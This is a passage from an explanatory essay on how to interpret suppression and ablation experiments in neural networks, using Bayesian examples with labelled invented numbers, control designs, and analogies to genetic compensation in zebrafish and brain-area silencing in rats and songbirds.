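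The verdict also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. On the 34 abstractive tasks tested by Şahin and colleagues, the masked model was significantly more accurate than the ordinary model on 13 and significantly less accurate on 9, though their average accuracies were close. The average alone would have suggested that the capability was kept, sentence classification alone that it was lost, and translation alone that it improved.

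### How much the compensation rate matters

The following illustrative example uses invented numbers to show how far each outcome should change our beliefs. Suppose that, before an experiment, we think there is a 0.5 probability that a capability normally depends on a structure. If it doesn't, the capability survives suppression 95% of the time, and the remaining 5% allows for accidental damage. If it does, the capability survives only when the network compensates, which happens with probability $c$. Because the two starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out in Bayes' rule:

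$$P(\text{depends}\mid\text{kept}) = \frac{c}{c+0.95} \qquad P(\text{depends}\mid\text{lost}) = \frac{1-c}{(1-c)+0.05}$$

| Compensation rate $c$ | Probability of dependence after "kept" | Probability of dependence after "lost" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.67 |

If networks rarely compensate, one "kept" result is strong evidence that the capability doesn't depend on the suppressed mechanism. If they compensate 60% of the time, the same result lowers the probability of dependence only from 0.50 to 0.39, and at 90% it barely changes it. A "lost" result remains informative at higher compensation rates than a "kept" result does.

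How much we can learn from a result therefore depends on how often networks compensate. To estimate that rate, we need cases where other evidence shows that ordinary networks use the structure for the capability, as they use induction heads to copy random tokens. We can't just count "kept" results, because some of those capabilities never needed the structure.

Repeating an experiment helps less than we might expect. With a compensation rate of 60%, it would take five independent "kept" results to lower the probability to about 0.09, roughly the same as one result at a rate of 10%. Runs that differ only in their random seed aren't independent, because they share an architecture and a dataset and so may all compensate in the same way.

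Accidental damage, by contrast, weakens the evidence from a lost capability but not from a kept one. Suppose the chance of such damage rises from 5% to 30%, whether or not the capability depends on the structure. Without dependence, the survival rate falls from 0.95 to 0.70. With dependence, it falls in the same proportion, to about 0.44 if it was 0.60 before. "Lost" now raises the probability of dependence only to 0.65, instead of 0.89, while "kept" still lowers it to 0.39. The BERT experiment's main result is a loss, so its lack of a control for lost local context is a serious gap.

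### Three claims about necessity

"Depends on" can mean three different things:

1. The trained network uses the structure.
2. Ordinary training reaches the capability by way of the structure.
3. No network of the same design can have the capability without the structure.

Ablation is an imperfect test of the first claim. Chen and colleagues point out that a structure may have lost its purpose during training but become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does harm. Suppose one component writes a useless signal and another cancels it. Together they contribute nothing, but ablating only the second leaves the signal in the residual stream, where it can disrupt the answer. Ablating both would show that the network works without them.

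Testing the second claim requires an intervention during training. If researchers delay the structure by different amounts and the capability always appears soon after it, as in BERT, ordinary training probably reaches the capability through the structure or something closely tied to it. If the capability appears at its usual time without the structure, the claim becomes less likely. If it appears without the structure but much later, the claim could still be true, because the network may have taken a slower route that ordinary training doesn't use.

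A structure can also be necessary for learning a capability but not for using it afterwards. Researchers could test this by suppressing the structure from the start of training in one network and removing it from another after training. The first-epoch harm that Ranadive and colleagues found when they penalized class-selective neurons may be a related case, unless it was a side effect of the penalty.

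A single counterexample is enough to refute the third claim. For example, ordinary models rely on the usual induction pattern to copy random text, but the penalized models of Şahin and colleagues refute the claim that every transformer needs it. A counterexample doesn't have to come from training, because a network with weights set by hand would also do. Proving the third claim would take a mathematical argument about what the architecture can compute, since no number of failed training runs would be enough.

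Chen and colleagues make the second claim when they call syntactic attention structure necessary for grammatical capabilities to develop. They also remark that the model eventually represents some of these capabilities in other ways, which counts against the third claim.

### Checks that separate the explanations

A matched control intervention disturbs the network as much as the real one without suppressing the target structure. Şahin and colleagues used random masking as this control, excluding the same number of tokens as their copying rule did. Chen and colleagues instead made their penalty as specific as possible, which reduces the risk of side effects but can't show how much damage remains.

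Researchers also need several measures of the structure, because a low score may mean only that the network performs the computation in a form the score doesn't detect. Leavitt and Morcos, for example, searched for selectivity in combinations of neurons as well as in single ones. Şahin and colleagues measured where the masked model's heads attended, which tokens their outputs promoted, and how ablating them changed the predictions. All three measures indicated weaker copying.

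If researchers suspect that a component has replaced the suppressed structure, they can ablate it in both the suppressed and the ordinary network. The following invented accuracies show what a replacement would look like:

| Network | Intact | Suspected replacement ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 93% |
| Suppressed | 94% | 40% |

The component matters far more in the suppressed network, as we would expect if that network had compensated. If accuracy fell to 40% in both networks, the component would probably be part of the ordinary mechanism, and the capability may never have depended on the suppressed structure. A small drop in both would be harder to interpret, because self-repair could hide the component's contribution.

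Longer training helps distinguish a delayed capability from a lost one, but it isn't always practical. Chen and colleagues set up their BERT training for a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, because longer runs often became numerically unstable. Restarting those runs would have introduced abrupt changes unrelated to grammar.

Lifting the suppression partway through training tests whether the network can still form the suppressed mechanism, and can help assess any substitute. If the mechanism forms and performance improves, the substitute was probably worse than the original. If it doesn't form, the remaining loss helps show whether the network has little left to gain from the mechanism or can no longer form it.

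Estimating how often a network compensates requires more seeds. If all three runs of an experiment lose a capability, the true compensation rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten losses out of ten would lower this limit to 26%, and thirty out of thirty to about 10%. A small sample can also miss a second solution. About 69% of the networks that Wang and Murfet trained on the original bracket data learned to count brackets without checking their order. If they had trained only three networks, the chance that all three learned this rule would have been about one in three.

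Finally, researchers can test a network on inputs where two possible algorithms give different answers. To test whether the suppressed BERT ignores sentence structure, they could compare "The bird near the trees ___" with "The trees near the bird ___". The two sentences contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order can't predict "builds" in the first and "build" in the second.

### Missing genes in zebrafish

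Biologists face a similar problem when an animal develops normally without a particular gene. They can knock out the gene by changing its DNA so that it no longer produces a working protein, or knock it down by reducing how much protein the cell makes from it while leaving the DNA intact. One knockdown method uses a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that blocks the gene's messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy from which the cell makes the protein.

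Knocking down a gene and mutating it often give different results. *Systematic genome editing of the genes on zebrafish Chromosome 1 by CRISPR/Cas9* (2020) notes that many zebrafish mutants lack the defects reported after knockdown. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, discuss two explanations. The knockdown may have done unrelated damage, or the mutants may have compensated for the missing gene.

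Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) tested both explanations with the zebrafish gene *egfl7* in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*. Knocking the gene down caused severe blood vessel defects in embryos. Mutants without a working copy looked almost normal and grew into fertile adults, though a few (fewer than 5%) had brain bleeds as larvae.

To find out whether the morpholino did unrelated damage, the researchers injected it into embryos of which about a quarter were mutants. The mutants had no working *egfl7* to block, so any additional harm to them would have to be a side effect. If side effects caused all the defects, about 8 of the 32 affected embryos they examined should have been mutants, but only 3 were. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 affected embryos was a mutant. The morpholino therefore seems to have caused most of the defects by blocking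 *egfl7*.

The researchers then looked for what protected the mutants. Of more than 6,000 proteins, only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly between mutants and normal embryos, and the mutants had more than five times as much of it. It shares an important part with the missing protein. Genes for two related proteins were also more active in the mutants, but not in the knockdown embryos. When the researchers gave knockdown embryos mRNA for proteins of this family, a significant proportion no longer had the circulation defects. This shows that the extra proteins can compensate for the missing one. Removing them from the mutants would test whether the mutants depend on them.

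*Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (2018) reports a second case, in which zebrafish compensated when a muscle gene was mutated but not when it was knocked down.

Researchers could run a similar control for side effects in neural networks by applying the copying penalty to a one-layer transformer, which can't form the usual induction circuit. If the penalty made the model much worse at predicting text, side effects would be the likely cause.

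However, compensation starts differently in zebrafish and in networks. Rossi and colleagues found that mutants for another gene, *vegfaa*, increased the activity of a related gene. Embryos did not do so when the researchers knocked *vegfaa* down or blocked its protein, so the loss of function was not the trigger. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, attributes the response to the process by which cells destroy faulty mRNA, and notes that the response can vary with an animal's age.

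Training changes a network only in response to its loss. The network compensates because removing a function increases its errors, however the function was removed. The knockdowns show that an embryo, by contrast, may fail to compensate even when it badly needs the missing function. How often zebrafish compensate therefore tells us little about how often networks do.

### Silenced brain areas in rats and songbirds

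In neuroscience, briefly silencing a brain area can disrupt a skill more than destroying the area does. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the skill. When the researchers later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats and tested it ten days afterwards, its performance was unaffected.

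The same contrast appeared in zebra finches. Silencing an area called Nif made the birds' songs as unstructured as those of young birds just learning to sing. After permanent damage to Nif, other birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before.

Recordings helped explain the difference. Nif normally stimulates another area, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, activity in HVC fell immediately and then recovered over the following hours and days. In a computer model, the song recovered when individual HVC neurons adjusted themselves to restore their normal activity. The birds didn't need practice to recover, so relearning can't explain the recovery.

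Otchy and colleagues call a brain area permissive for a behaviour if other areas need its activity but no information from it, and instructive if it supplies essential information. Ablation experiments in neural networks can make a similar distinction. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes both its information and its background level. Replacing it with its average output removes the information specific to the current input but keeps the background level. If a network fails with zeros but works with the average, it may need only the component's background level.

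The rats needed motor cortex to learn the lever task, but not to perform it once they had learned it.

Recovery from permanent damage can mean either that the damaged area was never directly involved or that another area compensated for it, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out. Researchers can test for compensation by removing the suspected substitute as well. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that lose only one have temporary difficulty, but animals that lose both have lasting problems.

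Unlike the finches, an ablated network with fixed weights doesn't recover over time, because its neurons don't adjust themselves as those in the birds' brains appear to. LayerNorm does rescale the remaining activity, but only within the same forward pass. To imitate the birds' recovery, researchers could adjust each later neuron's bias and scale until its average activity returned to normal, without training the network on the task. If this restored the capability, the ablation had mainly disrupted the later components' working range. If it didn't, there would be a stronger case that the network needs information from the ablated component.
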